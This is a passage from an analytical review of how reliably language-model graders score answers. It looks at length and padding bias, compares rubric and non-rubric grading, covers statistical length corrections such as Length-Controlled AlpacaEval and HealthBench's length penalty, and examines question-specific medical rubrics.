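The label flips are more worrying. On FORTRESS, graders gave the expected verdict on only half of the flipped answers, ranging from 30% to 70% across graders. Either the graders missed that the substance had been reversed, or GPT-4o mini had failed to reverse it. The second explanation may be right, because on the agent transcripts, after humans had corrected the edits, three graders caught 14 of the 16 inserted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 there, caught 11. But this is weak evidence because the tasks are very different.

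Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both yes-or-no benchmarks (74% and 79%) and was within a point of the best on the essays. Per point of accuracy, it cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has about 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at any one time, though Dev and colleagues describe it as a small or moderately sized model with 17 billion. The makers of the other three graders don't publish their sizes. The experiment shows that a more expensive grader isn't necessarily more reliable, but it provides little evidence on whether larger graders are more stable.

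### Padding that makes an answer worse

The harness's longer versions contain additional explanation, and a grader that prefers one may have a good reason. A student who has never heard of freezing points would learn more from the longer salt answer in the table above. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, avoids this problem by padding answers with sentences they already contain:

"Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point. Below about −21 °C it stops working. Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point."

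Repeating a sentence makes the answer longer and wastes the reader's time without adding information, so the padded version is strictly worse than the original. The right verdict is less certain for an elaborated answer. It is at best a tie, and one can always argue that the elaboration made the answer clearer. Because a program does the repeating, there is also no risk that a model has added a new fact or mistake.

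Padding answers with repetition is a limited test because repetition is easy to spot. A grader may reject it and still reward fluent filler, so a low rate of preference for the padded answer doesn't show that the grader is free of length bias.

KC tested one grader, a version of Qwen2.5-7B compressed to run on an ordinary Apple computer, on ten answers in each of four languages. Two levels of padding and both orders of presentation gave 40 verdicts per language. The grader preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English verdicts (7.5%), 7 each in Arabic and Swahili (17.5%), and 10 in Hindi (25%).

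I would be wrong to read these numbers as pure length bias, however small the padding.

The grader was generally weak. In English, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of all comparisons, and it also chose answers with missing sentences, shuffled sentences or corrupted numbers. Across all five kinds of damage, it chose the worse answer in 18.5% of English comparisons and 34% of Swahili ones, excluding those it called ties. Hindi was the only language in which it chose padded answers more often than damaged answers overall.

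The padding was also very light. KC gives the number of repeated sentences as ⌈s(0.5 + s)⌉, where s is the severity and the brackets mean rounding up. The two severities, 0.3 and 0.6, give 0.24 and 0.66 before rounding, so by this formula both add a single sentence. The tool's combined reliability score deducts points for verbosity only when a grader prefers the padded answer more than half the time, so none of the rates above affected it.

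The prompt contained the task, the two answers and a request to reply "A", "B" or "tie". KC describes no rubric, so BabelJudge has no results on rubrics, though it would be a good way to test them.

### The same rewrites under different rubrics

Chen and colleagues write in their survey of rubrics that explicit criteria make evaluation "harder to distort". *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a general framework for rubric grading, is more cautious and lists verbosity bias among the problems the framework doesn't explicitly address. Testing Chen and colleagues' claim requires giving the same rewritten answers to graders with and without a rubric. The most informative test of this kind is an older one.

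For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected 516 harmless rewrites, many of them paraphrases, and 1,884 answers with planted errors. Seventeen graduate students compared the second group with the originals and moved any answers with harmless changes to the first. GPT-4-Turbo then graded all the answers with several prompts. Some asked for an overall score, some supplied a rubric, and some named one "axis" to judge, such as made-up content for factual questions. The last column of the table below combines the paper's four groups of errors.

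| Prompt | Harmless rewrites that kept their score | Planted errors that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 83% | 42% |
| Overall score with explanation | 71% | 51% |
| Rubric with explanation | 96% | 33% |
| One axis with explanation | 96% | 33% |
| Axis and rubric with explanation | 97% | 31% |

The rubric made scores far more stable, but it also made the grader miss two-thirds of the errors instead of half. It reduced the grader's response to harmless changes much more than its response to errors. With equal numbers of harmless rewrites and planted errors, about 64% of score changes under the overall prompt with explanation would come from real errors, compared with about 89% under the rubric.

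The rubric grader often missed two kinds of error that tend to shorten an answer. Removing a critical fact led the overall grader with explanation to lower its score in 25 of 69 cases, and the rubric grader in 1. When an answer did less than the question asked, they lowered their scores in 57 and 8 of 100 cases, respectively. A grader that misses these errors will seem robust to length partly because it fails to detect missing content.

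Some of the rubric's apparent effect may come from its scoring scale. The rubric prompts used a scale from 1 to 3. Doddapaneni and colleagues adapted their overall prompts from earlier work, including that of Zheng and colleagues, whose prompt for single answers uses a scale from 1 to 10. A scale with fewer levels would by itself leave more scores unchanged, both after harmless changes and after small errors. Widening the rubric scale to five levels improved error detection only slightly, which suggests that the scale isn't the whole explanation, but the researchers don't report how the wider scale affected scores for the harmless rewrites.

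A cleaner control would keep the scale and criteria the same and change only whether the grader works through the criteria separately. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses a similar control for a different task, checking answers against a reference. Its holistic prompt lists correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, and includes an instruction not to break the answer into parts.

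When GPT-4-Turbo compared two answers, adding rules to the prompt left stability on harmless rewrites at 74%, and adding both rules and an axis gave 72%. Rules alone worsened error detection in three of the four groups of errors, while rules and an axis together improved it in all four. The large gain in stability therefore appeared only in single-answer scoring, where the difference in scales may have contributed to it.

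Among studies from 2025 and 2026, Soumik's comes closest to testing length and style directly. The five graders judged the same expanded answers with a bare prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with a combined method that added a five-criterion rubric and a second run in the reverse order. The figures are again the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.

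| Grader | Bare prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the combined method, four of the five graders favoured the longer answer more than they had with the bare prompt. Most of the rise for GPT-4o and Claude came with the reasoning instruction, and the further changes were only a few verdicts out of 50. Still, these results show no sign that the rubric reduced length bias. Its criteria included completeness and reasoning depth, which a padded answer can easily seem to satisfy.

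The rubric didn't help with formatting either. Step-by-step reasoning cut the preference for headings and bullets from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but with the combined method the preference was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. Soumik also tested the rubric alone on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Accuracy changed by two points or less for four graders and fell from 66.5% to 58.5% for Llama.

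*HoWToBench* (2026), a test of long-form writing, uses a more elaborate grader, which organises the evaluation as a tree. The paper compares it with an LLM grader that plans its own evaluation, using 50 pieces of writing altered by repeating up to three paragraphs, dropping passages or changing the genre. The tree grader lowered its scores after every kind of damage, while the self-planning grader proved vulnerable. The test applies the same idea as KC's padding test and adds a comparison of graders, but the two graders differ in much more than their criteria, so the criteria may not explain the result.

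A rubric's content can matter more than its form. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave the same security reports, some with planted flaws, to graders with different rubrics. Graders using six hand-written yes-or-no checks passed 96% of the correct reports, while those using twelve model-written checks passed 4%. Rewriting either list as a paragraph hardly changed its result. Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report was for something the task did not require, such as advice on fixing the problem.

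Asgari and colleagues didn't test length, but a longer report is more likely to contain such extras. A rubric like this could therefore reward length even if the grader applied it faithfully. The rubric could also easily pass a stability test, because a grader that fails nearly every report will seldom change its verdict when someone rewrites one.

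## Separating length from content: an experiment with national examination questions

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, looked for length bias in the grading of Taiwanese national examinations by comparing answers that two models wrote to the same questions. This is a less direct way to vary length than rewriting an answer. Longer answers to a question tended to score higher, but one model wrote more than twice as much as the other and scored about the same overall. Lin concludes that graders with a rubric reward an answer for the criteria it covers, whatever its length. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but also with a modest length bias.

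### The questions, the writers and the graders

The experiment tests Any-to-Bench, a tool that turns exam papers into tests for language models. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each paper once to extract the questions and their rubrics, and cheaper models do all the grading. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with any criteria and score levels that the examining board publishes.

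Lin picked 24 questions from 21 exam papers set between 2024 and 2026. The questions cover eight subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, civics and Chinese, and are worth 1 to 25 points each. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered them in six configurations, with each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies).

The same six configurations then graded every answer sheet three times. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers to check both ends of the scale. The main study therefore has 8 sheets × 6 graders × 3 rounds × 24 questions = 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks on the 16 questions that have an official answer.

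The graders agreed closely. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders for 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the mean score of the answers Luna wrote from 0.790 to 0.934, but it changed graders' mean scores by at most 0.006. Lin added six configurations of more expensive models as a check, and they gave much the same scores.

However, close agreement is weak evidence against length bias. If every grader gave long answers the same small bonus, they would still agree, and the bonus would count towards the differences between answers.

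### How longer answers can score higher without a length bias

For each of the six graders, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. These correlations alone do not establish that the graders strongly preferred length, because the model family with longer answers did not score higher overall. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and had a mean score of 0.875, while Sonnet's averaged about 520 characters and had a mean score of 0.868. At high effort, Luna's answers were less than half as long as Sonnet's and scored 0.055 higher.

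An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the question about salt and ice is worth three points, one each for saying that salt dissolves in the water on the ice, that the freezing point falls, and that salt stops working in severe cold. A terse model uses 100 characters per point, and a wordy model uses 230. Each writes three answers, and the grader counts only the points made.

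| Writer | Points covered | Length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Terse | 2 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Terse | 3 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Wordy | 1 | 230 | 0.33 |
| Wordy | 2 | 460 | 0.67 |
| Wordy | 3 | 690 | 1.00 |

Across the six answers to the question, length and score have a rank correlation of 0.72, because each model's answers get longer as they cover more points. But length doesn't predict which model scores higher. The wordy model's answers are on average 2.3 times as long as the other model's without covering more points, and both models have an average score of 0.67.

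Lin explains the examination results in the same way and calls them an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

The correlation may also be due to the blank sheet, which is always the shortest and always scores zero. Lin limits the agreement statistics to the six sheets that models wrote, but doesn't specify whether the length correlation also excludes the blank one. If all six models got full marks on a question, adding the blank sheet would by itself produce a rank correlation of 0.61, whatever the lengths of the other answers.

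### What equal averages leave open

Equal averages rule out a length bias only if the two models' answers deserved equal scores. Suppose Luna's answers deserved 0.87 and Sonnet's deserved 0.82, but the graders added 0.05 to Sonnet's because they were longer. The averages would be the same as they are now. Nobody graded the answers by hand, so there is no independent estimate of the scores they deserved. The blank and official sheets can't provide one because they test only the extremes.

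Luna rose from 0.790 to 0.934 at nearly constant length, which is good evidence that the graders respond to content. The experiment does not test how they respond to length, because it includes no rewrites that change an answer's length while preserving its content.

A small bias would also be hard to detect with 24 questions. If the gap between the two families varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about ±0.06. Padding also had few chances to raise a score, since six of the questions have a single right-or-wrong criterion and many other answers were already close to full marks. (Lin also doesn't label the two family means. The scores in the paper's test for self-preference imply that the higher one, 0.875, belongs to Sonnet, the wordier model. The gap is negligible, but it runs in the direction that a length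 bias would produce.)

The essays are even less informative. They give a wordy writer the most room to add length, but the graders scored the six configurations' essays within 0.04 of one another, whether they graded with a 26-level rubric or no guidance. Lin acknowledges that the essays may have been equally good or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart. In the second case, similar scores for long and short essays would not be evidence that the graders are robust to length, since a grader that gave every essay the same score would produce the same result.

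Even if the graders had no length bias, the rubric might not be the reason. Lin had the same models grade some of the answers without a rubric, but the paper appears to report no length analysis for that condition. Some graders give padded answers little advantage even with a bare prompt, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did in Soumik's experiment. Lin has published the grading reports, so another researcher could check whether length predicted scores more strongly without the rubric.

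Asking the same model for answers of different lengths separates the effect of length from the effect of which model wrote the answer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 406 clinical questions, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Two models were asked for concise, default and detailed answers. From concise to detailed, the median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length.

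This result doesn't establish a bias either, because length varied together with content, as it had varied together with the author in Lin's experiment. In a separate check on 1,296 criterion-level verdicts, the automatic grader agreed well with the majority vote of three physicians (a kappa of 0.861), so much of the increase probably reflects criteria that the longer answers really met.

### What the detailed criteria added

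Lin's more useful result for rubric design comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. For the 12 questions with the most detailed marking guidance, the six graders marked the same answer sheets again, first with the official answer but no criteria or score levels, and then with only the question and the answer being marked.

| What the grader received | Reliability (ICC) | Change in mean score | Spread between writers, relative to the full rubric |
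|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

The last column gives the median for the five questions on which the writers' scores differed substantially. Removing the criteria and levels had almost no effect on reliability or discrimination. Removing the official answer as well made the graders more generous and less consistent with one another.

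Without an official answer, a grader has to solve the question itself. It could apparently do so for one mathematics question and one civics question, where the spread between writers was 108% and 102% of its original size. On questions that only an answer key can settle, the spread fell to 30–36%. Reasoning effort also started to matter, with Luna's scores without a rubric differing from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

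So when a grader has a good answer key, detailed criteria may add very little. The FLASK experiment also suggests this, since removing the reference answer did far more damage than removing the rubric text. For an exam question, the key may also contain much of the information that the criteria would provide. If the official answer names two causes and one consequence, the grader can look for those three things without a separate list.

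No condition gave the graders criteria while withholding an existing official answer, so the experiment doesn't show that criteria are useless without one. Having criteria but no official answer is the usual situation for open-ended requests to a chatbot. Three of the 12 questions also have no official answer, so the "official answer only" condition gave the graders nothing for those three, and the comparison rests on the other nine.

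Reliability is also an imperfect measure of how well the graders did. On the six questions for which the boards publish no criteria, the ICC was only 0.466, compared with at least 0.944 on the others. But the gap between the most and least generous grader was no larger on those six questions (0.080) than in the two groups with the most detailed criteria (0.085 and 0.092). The ICC was low because the graders gave all the answers similar scores, a problem that may also have affected the readability ratings in FLASK.

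LongJudgeBench, which tests graders on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), includes the combination that Lin left out. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight grader configurations with a rubric, with reference material, with both and with neither. On the tasks that allow all four settings, agreement with expert judgments averaged 52.6% with neither, 55.4% with a rubric alone, 58.7% with a reference alone and 57.9% with both.

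Most of the gain from references came from one dataset, in which the grader only has to decide whether a final answer is correct. A reference raised accuracy there from 54.9% to 81.7%. On average across the other tasks, which involve research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews, the rubric added about 3 points and the reference about 2. Lin's finding thus seems to apply best to questions whose answers can be checked against a key. For a long report, a reference is just one of many possible good reports, and written criteria seem to help the grader at least as much.

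### Correcting scores for length after grading

Another approach adjusts the scores after grading and leaves the grader's prompt unchanged. The best-known method is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a fixed baseline model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

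The win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts:

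P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The third term allows for instruction x being harder for one model than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate from the other two.

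Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its raw win rate is 60%, and φ is 1. A probability of 60% corresponds to 0.41 on the logistic scale, and the length term contributes tanh(1) = 0.76. Subtracting the length term leaves −0.36 (before rounding), which corresponds to a corrected win rate of 41%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rates under the concise and detailed instructions moved much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), and public voters may also prefer longer answers.

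Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NoeVera*, apply a similar correction to rubric scores. NoeVera is a research assistant for engineers who run language models, and two LLM graders scored its answers and those of competing systems. For each system, the researchers fit a mixed-effects model:

score = a + b · ln(length) + u_task + error

The term u_task gives every task its own starting level, so a task that is hard and also needs a long answer doesn't distort the estimate of b. The corrected score is the model's prediction at 1,240 words. The correction changed scores by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and left the ranking of the systems unchanged.

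The size of the correction depends on b and on how far a system's typical answer is from 1,240 words, so a correction this small doesn't necessarily mean that length had little effect on the graders. If b were 0.10, a system that typically wrote 1,300 words would lose 0.005, while one that typically wrote 2,480 words would lose 0.07. In NoeVera's benchmark, the rank correlations between length and score were modest, from 0.15 to 0.22 depending on the type of task.

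### When the correction removes credit for content

All these corrections treat the statistical association between length and score as a fault to remove. That would be a mistake in the invented table above, where the association comes entirely from the number of points covered. For the terse model, the score rises by 0.33 with each extra 100 characters. Correcting its three answers to a common length of 200 characters adds 0.33 to the score of the shortest, subtracts 0.33 from that of the longest, and leaves all three at 0.67. The complete answer and the one that makes a single point now have the same score, although the grader had correctly told them apart.

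If completeness raises both length and score, the length coefficient in a regression on length alone includes the effect of completeness. No regression can avoid this without a separate measure of content.

Dubois and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A version of the correction without safeguards raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the bad results to shortness and then removed the effect of shortness. The published version restrains the length coefficient so that the model-quality term explains as much as possible first, but it still raised the win rate to 12.2%.

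A simpler method, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately and weights the two groups equally, was far easier to game. The same trick gained 40.8 points, presumably because the few answers left in the longer group were nearly all good.

HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' requests with physician-written criteria, uses a fixed penalty for length instead of a regression. An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The penalty is easy to understand, and a model's developer can't change it by manipulating the data. But it applies equally to a repeated sentence and a necessary warning about a drug.

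*MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models, gives average rubric scores on this benchmark by length. Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest, averaging 0.47, because they left out details that the criteria required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. If these are scores before the penalty, an answer in the middle of the 2,000 to 3,000 range would end up with about 66.5 points and one in the middle of the 4,000 to 5,000 range with about 63.6, so the penalty would reverse their order. That would be a mistake if the extra 2,000 characters contained three points' worth of useful medical information, which the penalty doesn't measure.

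The length adjustment can dominate the result. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that one experimental version scored 56.19 on the related benchmark HealthBench Hard before adjustment for length and 3.82 after it. When the scores differ this much, readers need both, along with the average answer length.

Applying one correction to every kind of task is also a problem because length may affect grading differently from task to task. In LongJudgeBench, Chen, Dong and colleagues sorted the documents in each of six datasets into four groups by length and measured how accurately four strong graders judged each group without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one set of research reports. For the other set of research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some graders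 were more accurate on longer pieces of creative writing, and medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

These figures measure how often graders were right, so they don't show whether the errors favoured the longer document. In one case, the grader clearly favoured a long answer. A user had asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general software syntax, and dealt with the orientation problem in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A length penalty would have brought the score closer to the human one, but it would have deducted just as much from an equally long answer that solved the problem.

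## Generic and question-specific rubrics compared on medical conversations

Criteria written for a single question list the content that deserves credit, which a length penalty does not. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, has such criteria for thousands of conversations. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used it to compare question-specific criteria with broader ones. The specific criteria were better at telling good answers from bad ones, but the researchers made the bad answers in a way that favoured the specific criteria.

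### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. The model under test replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

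A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good reply should do, and negative points penalise a fault. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which evaluates a medical assistant, gives the calculation:

score = total points of the criteria met / total of all positive points

The denominator excludes negative points. A reply that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1, and a reply with serious faults can score below 0. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative reply score to 0 before averaging, while *KMed-31B Technical Report* averages the scores first and raises only a negative average to 0. Two replies scoring −0.4 and 0.8 average 0.4 by the first method and 0.2 by the second.

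One HealthBench user is in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric for this question has nine positive criteria, worth 75 points in total, and five negative ones at −10 points each.

Suppose a short reply tells her to have the staff arrange a transfer, to work with them on transport and to seek emergency help. It also names the main warning signs and stresses that time is critical. Meeting these five criteria earns 46 points (10 + 10 + 8 + 9 + 9), for a score of 0.61. A more detailed reply also lists the common complications (8 points) and explains what to do about a prolapsed umbilical cord (7) and heavy bleeding (7). It earns 68 points, for a score of 0.91. The longer reply deserves its higher score here because it meets more of the criteria.

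If the detailed reply also had 1,500 characters on the history of midwifery, it would still score 0.91, because none of the five negative criteria covers irrelevant material. Four penalise unsafe or impractical advice, and one penalises failing to urge a transfer.

A rubric can include a penalty for such padding. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, use weights from −5 to +5 to grade long research reports, with negative weights for faults such as irrelevance and verbosity. The alternative is the length adjustment from the previous section, for which *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives the full formula:

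adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is in characters, and c is 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, more than twice the rate for HealthBench Professional. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The table shows both kinds of penalty for the invented replies, using the HealthBench Hard rate for length.

| Reply | Characters | Physicians' criteria | With −5 for irrelevance | With length adjustment |
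|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Detailed | 2,400 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Detailed, plus irrelevant history | 3,900 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Detailed, plus sound advice outside the rubric | 3,900 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Only the penalty for irrelevance distinguishes the last two replies. But the penalty applies only if the grader recognises the irrelevant material, and because the criterion is yes-or-no, it deducts the same five points for one irrelevant sentence as for ten paragraphs.

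The length adjustment can change which model comes first. On HealthBench Hard, with reasoning switched off, KMed-31B led with 41.9 before adjustment, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6 and Claude Opus 5 with 38.3. After adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2, Claude Opus 5 32.0 and KMed-31B 25.3. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700.

Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of the three research systems they tested, but did not establish whether the cause was coverage or length itself. Zhao and colleagues compared concise, default and detailed answers and found that scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. Correcting for length at that rate left the ranking of ten models unchanged on cases built from real laboratory reports and nearly unchanged on simpler scenarios (rank correlation 0.93).

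Adding up points also favours long replies in another way, because points earned elsewhere can outweigh a serious error. If the detailed reply recommended an unverified herbal treatment, it would lose 10 points but still score 0.77, well above the short, safe reply. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by giving no points to an answer with a safety-critical error.

### From no rubric to question-specific criteria

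Dhole and Agichtein tested graders of several sizes from the Qwen family of models. Each grader scored one good and one bad answer to a HealthBench question, at four levels of detail:

| Level | What the grader receives |
|---|---|
| No rubric | A request for a single score |
| Broad axes | Five criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following |
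| Shared criteria | 37 narrower criteria, each of which applies to many questions |
| Question-specific criteria | The physicians' criteria for that conversation |

With each rubric, the grader judged one criterion at a time and each answer separately. Accuracy measured the grader's ability to prefer the good answer. The question-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy. The 37 shared criteria also beat using no rubric, but Dhole and Agichtein don't claim that the five axes did. Their text gives only the order of the results, and a chart shows each grader's accuracy.

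Broad criteria produced many ties because the graders often marked them as met for both answers. Almost any fluent medical reply can seem clear and reasonably accurate. Suppose the five axes count equally and each answer meets each axis 90% of the time, independently. The two answers would get the same total in 46% of pairs. With ten equally weighted criteria that each answer meets half the time, they would tie in 18% of pairs. Unequal points would make ties even rarer.

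The comparison therefore depends heavily on how ties are counted, which Dhole and Agichtein don't explain. A grader that ties on 46% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others has an accuracy of 43% if ties count as failures and 66% if each counts as half a success.

Broad criteria often produce ties because nearly every competent answer meets them. They might do better in a test of stability for the same reason, since a competent answer will usually still meet them after someone rewords or pads it. This experiment includes no rewritten answers, so it measures only how well the rubrics distinguish between answers.

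### How the bad answers favour specific criteria

Physicians wrote the good answers. For the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave Qwen3-30B the same question and told it to write a reply that met criteria taken from other, randomly chosen questions. The reply to the woman in labour might also explain how to store insulin. It could be clear and medically accurate, but it would be unlikely to cover a prolapsed cord. The question-specific criteria check for the very material that these instructions made the model likely to omit.

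Bad medical answers more often address the right question but give a wrong dose or omit a warning. Question-specific criteria might still do better than generic ones on these answers, but probably by less, and they could miss a mistake that the physicians hadn't anticipated. Planting errors in otherwise good answers, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

Dhole and Agichtein also don't report the lengths of the answers or describe any attempt to match them. Physicians wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones, so the two sets may well differ in length and polish. If the model's answers were longer, a grader without a rubric may have chosen some of them for their length, and the advantage of specific criteria would then partly reflect robustness to length. If the physicians' answers were longer, a preference for length would have helped the grader without a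 rubric. Dhole and Agichtein have published the model-written answers, so this would be easy to check.

The good answers also fell well short of a perfect score, averaging 0.37 on 300 of the questions when the small model Qwen3-4B graded them using the physicians' own rubrics.

### Who writes question-specific criteria

Question-specific criteria take a lot of expert work. Sharma and colleagues put more than 2,800 hours into a benchmark with 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second criticised the draft until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and knew the topics they chose, but they weren't necessarily specialists.

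*PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, requires each grading criterion to be a complete sentence that makes sense by itself and, whenever possible, to be scored with full credit or none. The designers also collect several AI-generated answers to each question to test whether the wording is clear. Zhao and colleagues add that no medical claim should earn points twice in the same question, and that the weights shouldn't depend on the expected length of the answer.

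The rubric for the woman in labour breaks the rule against double counting. Three positive criteria, worth 28 points together, reward advice to get a transfer or emergency help, and a negative one deducts 10 for not giving it. This advice alone can therefore change the total by 38 points, about half of the 75 available. The rubric also partly contradicts itself, because one criterion gives 7 points for suggesting, among other things, light pressure in a prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

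Physicians can also write criteria that require things the question doesn't ask for. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, some criteria require the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case. Ten models averaged 0.165 on these criteria, compared with 0.366 on the criteria for applying the evidence. A model could therefore interpret a case correctly and still lose points. Asgari and colleagues found a similar fault in model-written checks for security reports.

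### How closely models match the physicians

Dhole and Agichtein tested whether a model could write whole rubrics without the human editing that FLASK's subquestions received. They had Qwen3-14B write criteria and point values for 300 HealthBench questions, then compared its rubrics with the physicians'.

For each model-written criterion, Qwen3-4B rated its similarity to the physicians' criteria, and the best match counted. The average of these best matches is the precision, P. The same calculation starting from the physicians' criteria gives the recall, R. The overall similarity combines the two:

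F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers had the model write rubrics without examples and with 20 random examples of questions paired with physicians' rubrics. A third method, which they call RubricRAG, used 20 examples from similar questions instead. They also trained the model on the physicians' rubrics, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which rewards better attempts.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Similarity (F1) | Rank correlation with scores under physicians' rubrics | Average score of physicians' answers |
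|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Examples from similar questions | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Training by imitation | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| Physicians' own rubric | – | 1.000 | 0.366 |

(The figures for similar questions are for the version without intermediate reasoning, which did better than the version with it.)

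Examples from similar questions helped more than either kind of training. Adding them reduced the share of physicians' criteria without a close match from 56% to 41%, and the share of model-written criteria without one from 56% to 42%. But near-duplicate pairs of criteria rose from 13% to 17%. The similarity measure doesn't penalise this repetition, because several versions of one criterion can all match the same physician-written criterion. In a points-based score, a repeated criterion gets extra weight.

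The average of −0.035 without examples is surprisingly low, and the rubric that the model wrote for the woman in labour suggests a reason. Its positive and negative criteria each total 17 points, but the negative ones describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. A grader that applies them literally deducts points for good behaviour, so a perfect answer scores 0. The physicians' negative criteria describe faults, as do most of those that the model wrote after seeing rubrics for similar questions. If this mistake was common, some of the benefit of examples came from showing the model how to phrase a penalty, which random examples could teach equally well. The table fits this explanation, since random examples accounted for most of the recovery in the average score, while examples from similar questions improved the rank correlation more.

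Even the best correlation, 0.545, leaves a lot of disagreement between the two rubrics. Because each question has only one physician's answer, the correlation shows whether the rubrics give high scores on the same questions, but not whether they would rank several answers to one question in the same order. Criteria based on similar questions were also better at picking the good answer over the bad one than criteria written with random examples or none, but this test used the same off-topic bad answers.

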